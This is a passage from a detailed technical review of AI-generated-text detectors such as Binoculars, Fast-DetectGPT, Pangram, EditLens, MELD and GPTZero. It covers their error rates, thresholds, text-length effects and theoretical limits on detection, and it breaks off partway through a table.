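The decline varies a lot with the type of text. In David's tests, Binoculars still detected 40% of GPT-4o's creative writing. Demetrio and colleagues found that Binoculars flagged all of their GPT-4o peer reviews.

In the most recent comparison, from November 2026, Tang and colleagues used three collections of unedited human and machine text and gave every detector a version of Falcon-7B for scoring.

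| Collection | Log-likelihood | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| DetectRL-X | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HART | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Both corrected scores did slightly worse than guessing on GEN. The models in *DetectRL-X* (2026) include DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max, which are old by the end of 2026.

The results behind these averages vary widely by writer model. In GEN, log-likelihood had an AUC of 0.78 for text from GPT-OSS-120B but 0.03 for text from the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. An AUC of 0.03 means the score separated human and machine text almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, because the machine text was less predictable than the human text. An editor who doesn't know which model may have written a text therefore can't tell whether a high score points to a human or a machine.

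*DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for running many detectors on common data, shows that results also depend on how researchers build the test. In one group of tests, Fast-DetectGPT's AUC was lower for GPT-4o than for ChatGPT on all three sets of texts. On news, it was 0.60 for GPT-4o and 0.73 for ChatGPT. In another group, which also used news, the AUC was at least 0.92 for each of the five models that generated the texts, including GPT-4o. Any claim about how well Fast-DetectGPT detects GPT-4o's writing should therefore specify the test data.

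One likely reason for the decline is that stronger models write less predictable text. *DACTYL* (2025) found larger models harder to detect than smaller ones from the same families, and its Binoculars results suggest that the larger models' wording was more varied. However, DeepSeek-V3, despite its size, was the third-easiest to detect of 11 models.

Tang and colleagues' detector, which is based on the effect of earlier context, uses a different correction. It scores each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the token immediately before it. From the gain due to the longer context, it then subtracts the gain expected at that position under the scoring model. This raised the AUC to 0.94 on GEN, 0.92 on DetectRL-X and 0.98 on HART. However, the method is new, and it still caught only 37% of GPT-OSS-20B's texts at a false positive rate of 5%.

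### What these scores still assume

All three methods need a scoring model that is similar enough to the unknown model that wrote the text. Bao and colleagues measured how much a mismatch reduces Fast-DetectGPT's performance. On news texts written by Llama-13B, its AUC was 0.95 when Llama-13B did the scoring, but 0.73 when GPT-J and GPT-Neo were used instead. For texts written by Llama2-13B, the AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.70.

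A poor choice of scoring model can make a corrected score perform worse than an uncorrected one. In *Telescope*, Nassif and Cooper averaged each detector's results over 12 scoring models with 135 million to 9 billion parameters. On ChatGPT essays from the collection that Hans and colleagues had used, Binoculars averaged an AUC of 0.88, although it had reached 1.00 with the Falcon pair. Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.56, and plain perplexity averaged 0.998. A corrected score depends on the scoring model for both the actual and the expected surprise, so it may have more sources of error.

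Scoring with models closer to current chatbots is difficult because the chatbots' owners don't disclose the full list of probabilities that these formulas need. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing probabilities, which lets Fast-DetectGPT score with a proprietary model. Many researchers keep the original models. Saha and colleagues, for example, ran Binoculars with the Falcon pair in 2026, three years after Falcon's release.

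These scores can miss machine text even when the scoring model is the one that wrote it. If software drew each token from the scoring model's full probabilities, the text's log probability would on average equal the expected value μ, and its Fast-DetectGPT score would be about 0. Bao and colleagues found that human texts also scored around 0, while their machine texts scored around 3. Those machine texts must therefore have favoured likely tokens more than the scoring model's probabilities do. Cutting off unlikely tokens has this effect, and preference training can have it too. Likewise, text drawn from Falcon-7B's full probabilities should have a Binoculars score of about 1, which is typical of human writing. Both methods detect an excess of likely tokens, so they miss text from a model that varies its wording enough.

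Correcting for the prompt is also only partly possible. When "capybara" first appears, the scoring model gives more ordinary words a higher probability, so the word still counts as evidence of a human author. An editor checking a peer review at least has the manuscript, which was probably part of any prompt, and could give it to the scoring model before the review.

Finally, these scores are less reliable on short texts. Suppose a machine text's log probability is 0.4 per token above expectation, and the standard deviation for a single token is 2. Over n tokens, the excess grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of n, so the Fast-DetectGPT score is 0.2 × √n. A sentence of 25 tokens would score 1.0, which could easily happen by chance. An abstract of 250 tokens would score about 3.2, and a review of 900 tokens would score 6. The Binoculars ratio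 doesn't grow with length like this, but it varies less when averaged over more tokens. Bao and colleagues found that Fast-DetectGPT's accuracy on stories rose steadily with length, and Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars also caught more machine text when it had more tokens.

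## Classifiers trained on human and machine writing

Zero-shot scores measure one trait of machine text, an excess of likely tokens. A trained classifier can use any trait that separates the human and machine texts in its training data, even one its developers didn't know about. But it can also learn differences that have nothing to do with whether a human or a machine wrote the text. If all the human examples were restaurant reviews and all the machine examples were essays, it could do very well just by recognising essays.

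### How a classifier computes its score

Most current classifiers start from a pretrained network, a language model that has already learned from large amounts of ordinary text. Developers then take four steps:

1. Collect texts by people and by language models, and label each one.
2. Pass each text through the pretrained network, which turns it into a list of numbers. Texts with similar wording and content get similar numbers.
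3. Add a small network that combines these numbers into a single total, z.
4. Adjust the networks until z is positive for most machine texts and negative for most human ones.

The boundary between the two groups is at z = 0. A standard formula converts z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of 4.6 gives 0.99.

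Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2024), in *GigaCheck*, built a detector of this kind from Mistral-7B, a general-purpose language model. A small two-layer network uses the numbers that Mistral produces after processing the whole text. A second component marks where machine-written passages begin and end, using a design borrowed from software that finds objects in photographs. They tested it on short texts that a person had started and ChatGPT had continued. In 68% of them, it found the exact sentence where ChatGPT took over, compared with 55% for the best older classifier. When they left one genre out of the training data and tested on that genre, the figure ranged from 33% for recipes to 64% for short stories.

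### Why a score of 0.99 is not a 99% chance

Developers often train on equal numbers of human and machine texts, as Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) did in *MELD*. Suppose a classifier's scores are perfectly accurate for such a mixture, so that 99 machine texts score 0.99 for every human text that does. An editor then runs it on submissions of which only 5% are machine-written. Human texts are now 19 times as common as machine texts, so the ratio of machine to human texts scoring 0.99 becomes 99 to 19, and the chance that a machine wrote one of them is 84%.

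Real scores are rarely that accurate to begin with. Training keeps pushing z further from 0 even for texts the classifier already gets right, which leads to extreme scores. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) found in *EditLens* that an earlier version of Pangram almost always gave scores very close to 0 or 1 to texts that a model had only polished, some of them very lightly. A classifier can also give an extreme score to a kind of text missing from its training data. Li and colleagues label their detector's output P(AI), but state that it isn't the probability that AI wrote the text.

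Pangram's newer scores place each window on a scale of AI assistance, according to the model card by Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), *Pangram 3.3*. They are not probabilities, although NeurIPS described them that way. Scores up to 0.25 mean human, 0.25 to 0.5 lightly assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 moderately assisted, and above 0.75 AI.

### OpenAI's two detectors

The GPT-2 output detector, which Cabanac and colleagues used on journal abstracts, is a classifier built on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that analyses text but doesn't write it. The detector is nearly useless against current chatbots. Li and colleagues tested its larger version on texts by four chat models from 2025 and 2026, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with a threshold that flagged 1% of human texts. It caught 1.4% of the machine texts, while flagging texts at random at the same rate would have caught 1%.

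OpenAI released another detector, the AI Text Classifier, in 2023 and withdrew it the same year because of its low accuracy. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) says that it was also based on RoBERTa and was trained on human text and the output of OpenAI's own models.

*On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023), which introduced a classifier for academic abstracts called CheckGPT, found that GPTZero correctly identified 98.1% of human abstracts but only 24.3% of ChatGPT's. GPTZero's detection rate fell as ChatGPT received more information for writing the abstract, from 42.5% in the first task to 8.1% in the third. The original GPTZero relied on perplexity and burstiness, so its inability to see the prompt may explain much of this pattern.

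### Pangram: mirrors and mistakes

Emi and Spero, who work at Pangram, attribute their classifier's accuracy mainly to its training data. They began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, including 3 million scientific papers, and set aside 4 million of the documents for testing. They then had language models write "mirrors", machine texts that each match a human document in topic and length. For a student essay, they would ask a model to suggest a title for it, then to write an essay of the same length under that title. Sometimes they also gave the model the opening sentences so that it would imitate the style. They removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay" because the classifier would otherwise learn to look only for those.

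Adding more pairs like this soon stopped helping. Accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 examples for each type of text, and it stayed below about 98% even with a million examples in total. Emi and Spero suspected that most texts were too easy to teach the classifier anything new, so they went looking for difficult ones:

1. Train a first classifier on 360,000 texts.
2. Run it on the whole pool of human documents and collect up to 10,000 wrongly flagged texts of each type.
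3. Have language models write a mirror of each one.
4. Add both sets to the training data, train again, and repeat until the classifier stops improving.

The new mirrors in step 3 are important because if Emi and Spero had added only the wrongly flagged texts, the classifier could have learned that, say, formulaic product reviews are always human. Since each review is paired with a machine-written mirror, the classifier has to use some other difference to tell them apart.

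| Human texts set aside for testing | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 1.54% | 0.04% |
| News | 0.55% | 0.001% |
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| Email | 6.60% | 0.00% |
| All types, weighted | 2.29% | 0.02% |

Most of these test documents came from the same collections as the training documents, so the table mainly shows how the classifier performs on familiar material. The exception is email, which Emi and Spero left out of training to test the classifier on a new type of text. Their report gives two false positive rates for it. The table lists 0.00%, but the text gives 0.8% for emails from the energy company Enron, which is 40 times the overall rate. According to the text, the rate fell to zero only after they trained the classifier on other Enron emails. An editor in a field that the training data barely cover should probably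 expect a rate closer to 0.8%.

### EditLens: how much did a model change?

A classifier with only two labels can't adequately describe AI-polished text. Thai and colleagues, three of the four from Pangram, point out that human and machine writing can mix in two ways. If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, each sentence has a single author. If a model rewrites a person's paragraph, every sentence combines the work of both, and individual words can't be correctly labeled as human or machine. EditLens instead estimates how extensively the text was rewritten.

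To create training data, the researchers had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edit human texts, using a list of 303 instructions that ranged from fixing mistakes to heavy rewriting. A separate network converted the original and edited versions into lists of numbers, and the distance between the two lists became the label. Texts with a distance below 0.03 were counted as human, because readers could not be expected to notice a change as small as a corrected typo. Three people with long experience of AI text also judged which of two edited versions a model had changed more. Their agreement with the distance measure was moderate, at 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

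Thai and colleagues then trained a language model with 24 billion parameters to predict the label from the edited text alone. The model assigns a probability to each of four levels of editing, and EditLens averages the levels, weighted by those probabilities. For example, if the levels count as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their probabilities are 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, the score is 0.63.

| Detector | Accuracy with three labels (human, AI-edited, AI-generated) |
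|---|---|
| EditLens | 90.2% |
| GPTZero | 74.7% |
| Earlier version of Pangram | 73.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 60.6% |
| Binoculars | 48.5% |

EditLens had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on the same kinds of text and the same three models. Two other results are better evidence that it measures AI editing specifically. One round of AI editing raised the average score of human texts by 0.38 but lowered that of AI texts by only 0.05. When human experts edited AI texts, the score fell in 88.9% of cases.

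EditLens does not receive the original text, so its score estimates how much editing text with similar wording has usually had. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times as often. A person who often uses these words may therefore get a higher score. EditLens's published training data contained reviews, stories, news and educational web pages, but no scientific papers or peer reviews.

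The same score can also mean different things in different versions. In that study, which used a version of EditLens built on Llama, any text scoring above 0.63 counted as AI-generated, while in Pangram 3.3 a score of 0.7 means moderately assisted.

A single score also does not show how a model edited the text. *MixDetect* (2026) scores every word, then multiplies the scope of the editing by its intensity to get an overall score. A score of 0.36 could mean that a model rewrote 40% of a review at an intensity of 0.9, or that it lightly edited 90% of the review at an intensity of 0.4. The overall scores rank texts in almost the same order as EditLens does (correlations of 0.91 and 0.94), but the word-level scores could show an editor whether the changes are concentrated in one part of the review, such as the list of weaknesses.

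Pangram adopted EditLens in version 3.0, which labelled 3.1% of polished reviews "AI" in the tests by Saha and colleagues. For Pangram 4, released in July 2026, eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* lists a rate of 0.01% on student writing edited with Grammarly and similar tools. Those edits may have been lighter, so the lower rate may not be due to the new version. In *Interpreting Pangram*, the developer Ronacher (2026) explains that Pangram 4 is also trained on partial edits of human texts, but warns that posts written with a model's help may still be labelled 100% AI.

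### MELD and the problem of new models

Chatbots change every few months, and a classifier can only train on those that already exist. *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026* (Thorat, 2026) summarises earlier research showing that classifiers do well on texts like their training data and worse on others, which suggests that they learn quirks of the dataset. For example, the F1 score of EditLens, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on text from a Llama model that Thai and colleagues had kept out of training.

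Li and colleagues designed MELD to transfer better. An ordinary classifier treats all machine text as one group, so it can do well on average while failing on text from a rare model. MELD learns a separate test for each of seven families of models, such as GPT or Llama, and all seven count equally in training. It gives every token a score, then averages the highest-scoring quarter, so that a long human section doesn't dilute the score of a short machine-written one. The training data include over a million AI rewrites of passages from scientific papers posted before 2021. Each rewrite matches its original in topic, length and mathematical content, much like Pangram's mirrors.

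For the comparison below, Li and colleagues used the four recent chat models on which OpenAI's old detector failed. None of the detectors had been trained on text from these models. At its threshold, each detector flagged 1% of the human texts.

| Detector | Type | Share of machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| MELD | Trained | 99.7% |
| ModernBERT-Detect | Trained | 95.5% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 17.0% |
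| RoBERTa-Large (OpenAI, for GPT-2) | Trained | 1.4% |
| RoBERTa-ChatGPT | Trained | 0.8% |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.6% |

A classifier can become unreliable as newer models appear. RoBERTa-ChatGPT separated human from machine text perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, on a 2023 collection close to its own training data, but its AUC on text from the new models was 0.39, which is worse than guessing. MELD's result is impressive, but its developers built the test themselves, and MELD had trained on text from older models in some of the same families. They also tested it on DeepSeek-V4, whose family was absent from the training data, and it detected 98% of that model's text.

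The thresholds in the table were set using the test texts themselves, which isn't possible when screening new submissions. MELD's stored threshold was meant to flag 1% of human texts, but in validation it flagged 1.6% of them, and 5.5% of those with at most 192 words. Li and colleagues therefore recommend setting a new threshold with human texts from the relevant field.

They also found that formatting affects some classifiers' scores. They took 400 passages from scientific papers and presented each in eight formats, with headings, lists, tables and so on. Changing the format typically moved ModernBERT-Detect's score more than a complete AI rewrite did, and in the worst format the classifier flagged 7.7% of the human passages. Stripping the formatting first reduced this to 0.8%. MELD strips formatting automatically.

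Li and colleagues list GPTZero as catching 92.9% of machine texts on RAID, a public benchmark that includes texts altered to evade detection, and MELD as catching 99.2%, both at a false positive rate of 1%. In tests by Thai and colleagues, GPTZero did worse on AI-edited text than on AI-generated text, with F1 scores of 0.51 and 0.90.

### Old test texts and new versions

Researchers measure false positives on texts written before ChatGPT, and developers train classifiers on such texts too. A famous essay from 2015 may therefore appear in both the training data and the test, a problem known as contamination. In the worst case, a classifier could memorise old texts as human and label everything else as AI. It would pass any false positive test that used those texts but would be useless for judging a new paper.

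*Scanning for Pangram errors* (VeryFinePrint, 2026) tested whether Pangram relies on memory, using scans of 45 old books with no digital edition. Pangram divided the text into 8,029 segments and labelled one "AI" and three "AI-assisted". All four contained tables that the scanning software, itself an AI system, had invented on blank pages. If Pangram relied on memory, it should have flagged far more of these books. The test therefore rules out the worst case, but Pangram's claimed false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 could still be somewhat optimistic. Even if the true rate were 1 in 2,700, a test of this size would find no false positives about 5% of the time. Old books are also weak evidence about scientific papers, and Masrour and colleagues warn that reference sections, templated writing and dense equations are more prone to false positives.

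Published error rates also go out of date, because the owners of closed systems can change their software at any time. Pangram released version 3.3 on 13 May 2026. On 15 May it changed how the software divides documents of over 450 words, and on 18 May it released a bug fix that altered up to 3% of predictions. An update that reduces errors overall can also increase them for some types of text. Pangram reported fewer false positives overall for version 3.3, but slightly more for human writing that had gone through Google Translate. An editor who quotes a score should record the exact version, as NeurIPS did.

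### Bender's criticism

In *Pangram is not an oracle* (19 October 2026), the linguist Emily Bender criticised how Pangram advertises its accuracy. She was responding to an accusation, supported by detector scores, that the winner of the Caine Prize for African writing had used a language model. Bender sees such accusations as part of a larger pattern of racism in which Black authors must meet impossible standards to prove their credibility.

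Accuracy is the share of all texts that a detector labels correctly, so it depends on the mix of texts in the test. If 990 of 1,000 texts are human, software that labels every text "human" is 99% accurate but detects no machine-written texts. A false positive rate is just as uninformative on its own, since the same software would score 0%. Bender objects that Pangram publishes case studies that each measure only one kind of error. One reports that Pangram 4 caught 998 of 1,000 texts by Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it included no human texts. Another reports no false positives in 25,996 student essays from a collection called PERSUADE, but it included no machine texts.

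Bender also finds the zero false positives suspicious, because perfect results often mean that test data have leaked into training. There is some reason for concern, since Emi and Spero used PERSUADE in their 2024 benchmark and list 23,000 student essays in their training data without naming the source. But the zero alone isn't strong evidence of leakage. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%. At that rate, 25,996 essays would produce about one false positive on average, and none about a third of the time.

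Pangram publishes both error rates elsewhere. Glickenhaus and colleagues report that Pangram 4 misses 0.34% of machine texts, and the model card for version 3.3 has separate tables for human and machine texts. In *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, Pangram complains that a competitor's error rate, given alone, "does not tell the whole story". Yet Pangram still advertises "99.9%+ Accuracy" on its home page, *AI Detector*, without saying what mix of texts the figure is based on.

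The error rates and AUC reported for Pangram 4 must come from different tests. Glickenhaus and colleagues give an AUC of 0.9916 alongside the two error rates, but a detector with those error rates on a single set of texts would have an AUC of at least 0.996. According to eesel AI, false positives were measured on a million English web texts, misses on about 520,000 generated texts, and the AUC on Pangram's own collection.

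Independent tests address part of the criticism, because they measure false positives and false negatives at the same setting. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found both error rates close to zero for Pangram. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 495 human passages from before 2022 and on texts by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models wrote some texts from a short prompt and others by imitating five passages by a particular author.

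| | Pangram 3.3.2 | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Machine texts missed, short prompt | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Machine texts missed, imitation | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |
| Scientific imitations alone | 25 of 99 | 24 of 99 | 29 of 99 |

Pangram and GPTZero clearly do much better than software that always gives the same answer, but they miss about a quarter of machine-written scientific text when the model has a style to copy. That is far more than a figure like 99.9% would suggest. Epoch AI's test can't rule out contamination, because its human passages came from well-known authors whose work was already online. VeryFinePrint's test can rule it out, but the only machine-written texts in it were included by accident.

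None of these tests used human writing from after ChatGPT's release, when authorship is much harder to verify. *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (deBoer, 2026) describes a case from that period. A reader accused deBoer of using AI in a 2025 essay because Pangram had scored a section of about 300 words as 100% AI. deBoer, who denies using AI for any published work, then submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, and Pangram scored it as 100% human. It also scored smaller pieces of the disputed section as human. At least one of these verdicts must be wrong, and a low average error rate doesn't show which. Emi and Spero strongly discourage using their classifier as the sole judge of academic misconduct.

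## From score to verdict: thresholds, text length and base rates

Someone must choose a threshold before a detector's score can become a verdict about a person. How strongly a flag then suggests machine writing depends on the length of the text and the proportion of machine-written texts among those being checked.

### Choosing a threshold

Raising the threshold reduces the number of human texts wrongly flagged but lets more machine text through. Jabarian and Imas measured this trade-off for Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four models each write a passage of similar length to match every one. The table gives the share of human passages that each detector wrongly flagged and the share of Claude Opus 4's passages that it missed, at thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

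| Detector | Human flagged, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Machine missed, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.10% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.27% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 30% | 37% | 42% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.71% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 98% | 95% | 90% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

RoBERTa-base misses very little machine text, but only because it labels nearly all text as machine-written. GPTZero's error rates hardly change when the threshold changes, which suggests that almost all of its scores are close to 0 or 1.

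Originality.ai's AUC on Claude Opus 4's text was at least 0.98 in every genre, despite its poor-looking figures. It ranked the passages almost perfectly but gave many of the machine-written ones low scores. On novels, which made up half the passages, the machine text scored only 0.42 higher on average than the human text, so a threshold of 0.5 missed much of it. The best threshold for novels was 0.0032. A high AUC means that some threshold would work well, but not necessarily the default.

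AUC is also a weak measure because it averages the true positive rate over every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, including rates no editor would accept, such as flagging 30% of honest authors. Overall accuracy is no better, since it depends on the mix of human and machine texts in the test set. A more useful measure is the share of machine text a detector catches when its false positive rate is fixed at a low level.

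Jabarian and Imas call such a limit a policy cap. For each cap, they looked for the threshold that kept false positives within it, then counted the machine passages each detector missed. The ranges below cover the four writer models.

| Detector | Missed at a cap of 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1.0–2.1% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.05–0.3% | 0–0.1% |
| Originality.ai | 7–51% | 1–23% | 0.4–14% | 0–0.8% |
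| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 0.2–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | 100% | over 99% | over 99% | 97–98% |

GPTZero's AUC was between 0.96 and 1 for every genre and writer model, but it caught no machine text when the false positive rate was capped at 0.5%. This is probably because about 14 of the 1,992 human passages (0.71%) were false positives that seem to have received the highest scores GPTZero gives. Any threshold strict enough to avoid flagging them would also miss all the machine text. A cap of 1% allows these 14 errors, and GPTZero then catches at least 97% of the machine text.

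A sample of 1,992 human passages is too small to test the strictest cap, since 0.01% of it is a fifth of a passage. Pangram flagged one passage at that setting, a rate of 0.05%, or five times the cap. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 human texts with no false positives, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%. *NormDetect* (2026) compares seventeen detectors at a false positive rate of 0.1%, using thresholds set on 3,000 human texts, so the three highest-scoring texts largely determine each threshold. The evidence is weaker if several texts share an author, as in Epoch AI's test, because a detector that flags one of a person's texts may well flag others.

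Deciding which labels count as a violation also sets a threshold. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on application essays that students submitted before ChatGPT's release. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI". Also counting GPTZero's "Mixed" label and accepting lower-confidence results raised its false positive rate by an order of magnitude. Pangram's rate was also much higher with "Mixed" included. A conference that counted "Mixed" as a violation of its no-LLM policy would therefore falsely accuse more people.

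### Moving a threshold to other kinds of text

A threshold of 0.5 does not mean the same thing for every detector. *Who Writes What* (2025) lists the false positive rates of eight open detectors at four thresholds, measured on the human-written texts in the public benchmark RAID. Five of the detectors are shown here.

| Detector | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | 100% | 99.3% | 21.0% | 0.05% |
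| Fast-DetectGPT | 47.3% | 23.2% | 13.1% | 1.7% |
| RoBERTa-base, for ChatGPT | 21.6% | 15.8% | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| RoBERTa-large, for GPT-2 | 6.1% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| Binoculars | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The table covers only one kind of error, so the zeros for Binoculars could mean that it flags hardly anything at these settings. *RAID* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, recommends first setting the threshold for open trained classifiers on human text from the relevant field, which Li and colleagues also recommended for MELD.

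The best threshold for a single detector can also differ widely between genres. Jabarian and Imas looked for the threshold with the largest gap between true and false positive rates. For Pangram, it was 0.002 on restaurant reviews, 0.24 on news and 1.0 on novels. The exact value for novels matters little, because Pangram separated human and machine novels completely and many other thresholds would have worked just as well. But a best threshold of 0.002 implies that some machine-written restaurant reviews scored close to zero, and a threshold suited to novels would miss them.

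The study's corpus consists of Amazon reviews, restaurant reviews, blogs, news, résumés and novels. It contains no abstracts, papers, peer reviews or AI-polished text. The human passages come from well-known public collections, which the detectors' developers may have used for training. The study is good evidence that Pangram beat its competitors on everyday writing in 2025, but an editor can't apply its thresholds or error rates to journal submissions or peer reviews.

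A low average false positive rate can also hide a high rate for one kind of text. *NormDetect* set its thresholds on eight kinds of text, including abstracts, with 375 human-written examples of each. At an overall false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector may flag three of these 3,000 texts. If all three were abstracts, the false positive rate for abstracts would be 0.8%, eight times the overall rate.

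Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that there is no single distribution of human writing. A mathematician's proof, a schoolchild's exam answer and a paper by a scientist writing in a second language come from different distributions, and a threshold that suits one may fail on another. A conference could set its threshold using its own reviews from before ChatGPT, which are at least in the same genre. But the detector may have been trained on those reviews, and people's writing has changed since.

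### Why short texts are hard

Suppose that machine text has an average log probability 0.3 per token higher than human text, and that individual tokens vary around their average with a standard deviation of 2.5. The standard error of an average over n tokens is 2.5/√n, so the separation between human and machine text grows with the square root of the length, as Fast-DetectGPT's score does. Measured in standard errors, it is

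separation = 0.3 / (2.5/√n) = 0.12 × √n

These numbers are illustrative, and the formula treats tokens as independent. If the averages also follow a bell curve, the separation determines the rest of the detector's performance.

| Length | Separation | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.85 | 0.73 | 7% | 1% |
| 400 tokens | 2.4 | 0.96 | 53% | 25% |
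| 1,000 tokens | 3.8 | 0.996 | 93% | 76% |

Fifty tokens is a couple of sentences, and 400 tokens is a review of about 300 words. At 400 tokens the detector has an AUC of 0.96, but it misses three quarters of machine-written text when its threshold is set to wrongly flag no more than one in 1,000 human authors.

To catch 95% at that setting, it would need about 1,560 tokens. If a newer model halved the gap to 0.15 per token, it would need four times as many, about 6,200, which is most of a paper. A good trained classifier needs less text because it gets more evidence from each token by using many traits at once. However, real tokens aren't independent, so a text contains less evidence than its length suggests.

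### Two theorems about the best possible detector

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit that applies to every detector, however clever. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the share of machine texts that fall in a set and the share of human texts that do. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are identical in distribution and 1 if they never overlap.

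The texts that a detector flags form such a set, so its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging that ceiling over all false positive rates gives the theorem:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine texts is 0.1, no detector can have an AUC above 0.595. With a TV of 0.5, the limit is 0.875, and a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of human texts can catch at most 50.1% of machine texts. According to Schnell, when human and machine texts are equally common, the lowest possible average error is (1 − TV)/2. A perfect detector could therefore exist only if humans could never write any of the texts a machine might write.

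Sadasivan and colleagues expect TV to shrink as models imitate people better, which would make detection harder. Their theorem shows only what follows if TV is small, so it does not prove that detection is impossible, though readers sometimes take it that way. Nobody can measure TV for real peer reviews, since that would require knowing the probability of every possible review.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, answered that TV grows as the detector sees more text. Two distributions that overlap heavily for one sentence overlap less for ten. For n independent sentences, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast. To reach an AUC of ε when the TV for a single sentence is δ, the best detector needs a number of sentences on the order of

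n ≈ (1/δ²) × log(1/(1 − ε))

For a target AUC of 0.95, this gives about 300 when δ = 0.1 and about 1,200 when δ = 0.05. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so the growth matters more than the exact numbers. This fourfold growth matches the earlier calculation, in which half the gap required four times the text. Chakraborty and colleagues also extended the theorem to dependent sentences. The more the sentences on a topic resemble each other, the more of them a detector needs.

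Their experiments agree with the direction of the theorem. When they gave longer passages to OpenAI's old detectors and ZeroGPT, the AUC rose from around 0.5 to around 0.9. In another test, a simple classifier went from 0.73 with one sample to 0.97 with two. Under the bell-curve assumptions above, doubling the evidence would raise an AUC of 0.73 to only about 0.81, so something in the design of the test probably helped too.

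The theorem doesn't support any fixed text length as sufficient for detection, because the length required grows without limit as δ approaches zero. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a survey of the field, however, interprets the theorem to mean that about 500 words should be enough even when TV is very small.

Schnell points out that the two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues describe how detection changes for a text of a given length as models improve, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe how more text can help. The pessimistic result from Sadasivan and colleagues is more practical for an editor, who can't make a review longer. Chakraborty and colleagues had in mind cases such as a Twitter account with many posts. An organiser could pool all the reviews by one person, but that would only help if the person wrote them all in the same way.

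### Minimum lengths and measured errors

Vendors deal with the problem by refusing short texts, or by warning about them.

| Software | Minimum length |
|---|---|
| Pangram, May 2025 | 50 words |
| Pangram 3.1, January 2026 | 75 words |
| Originality.ai, May 2026 | 100 words on the website, none for automated requests |
| Turnitin and iThenticate | 300 words |

Masrour (2025), in *Why does Pangram have a minimum word count?*, uses the word "delve" to explain the minimum. In Pangram's data, "delve" appeared nearly 15 times as often in AI text as in human text, but people also use it, and a fragment such as "a chance to delve into the" doesn't give the software enough context to tell whether AI wrote it. Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026) give the later, higher minimum in *Pangram 3.1*. Originality.ai's help page, *Minimum Word Counts For Scans*, warns that accuracy falls for texts under 100 words,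 but programmers can still submit text of any length.

Turnitin, which schools and universities use to check student work, raised its minimum text length from 150 to 300 words in 2023 because accuracy improved with length, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). It also began marking scores under 20% with an asterisk because false positives were more common in that range. Turnitin's *File requirements for an AI writing report* still sets a minimum of 300 words of long-form prose, as does *AI writing detection in the new enhanced Similarity Report view*, a guide to iThenticate, the related product for checking manuscripts. A typical 250-word abstract is too short for either product.

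Jabarian and Imas provide the most detailed figures on text length. The next table shows the share of human passages wrongly flagged and the highest miss rate among the four writer models. Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and genre using the same passages they tested on, so these results are a best case.

| Genre (average words) | Pangram: flagged / missed | GPTZero: flagged / missed | Originality.ai: flagged / missed |
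|---|---|---|---|
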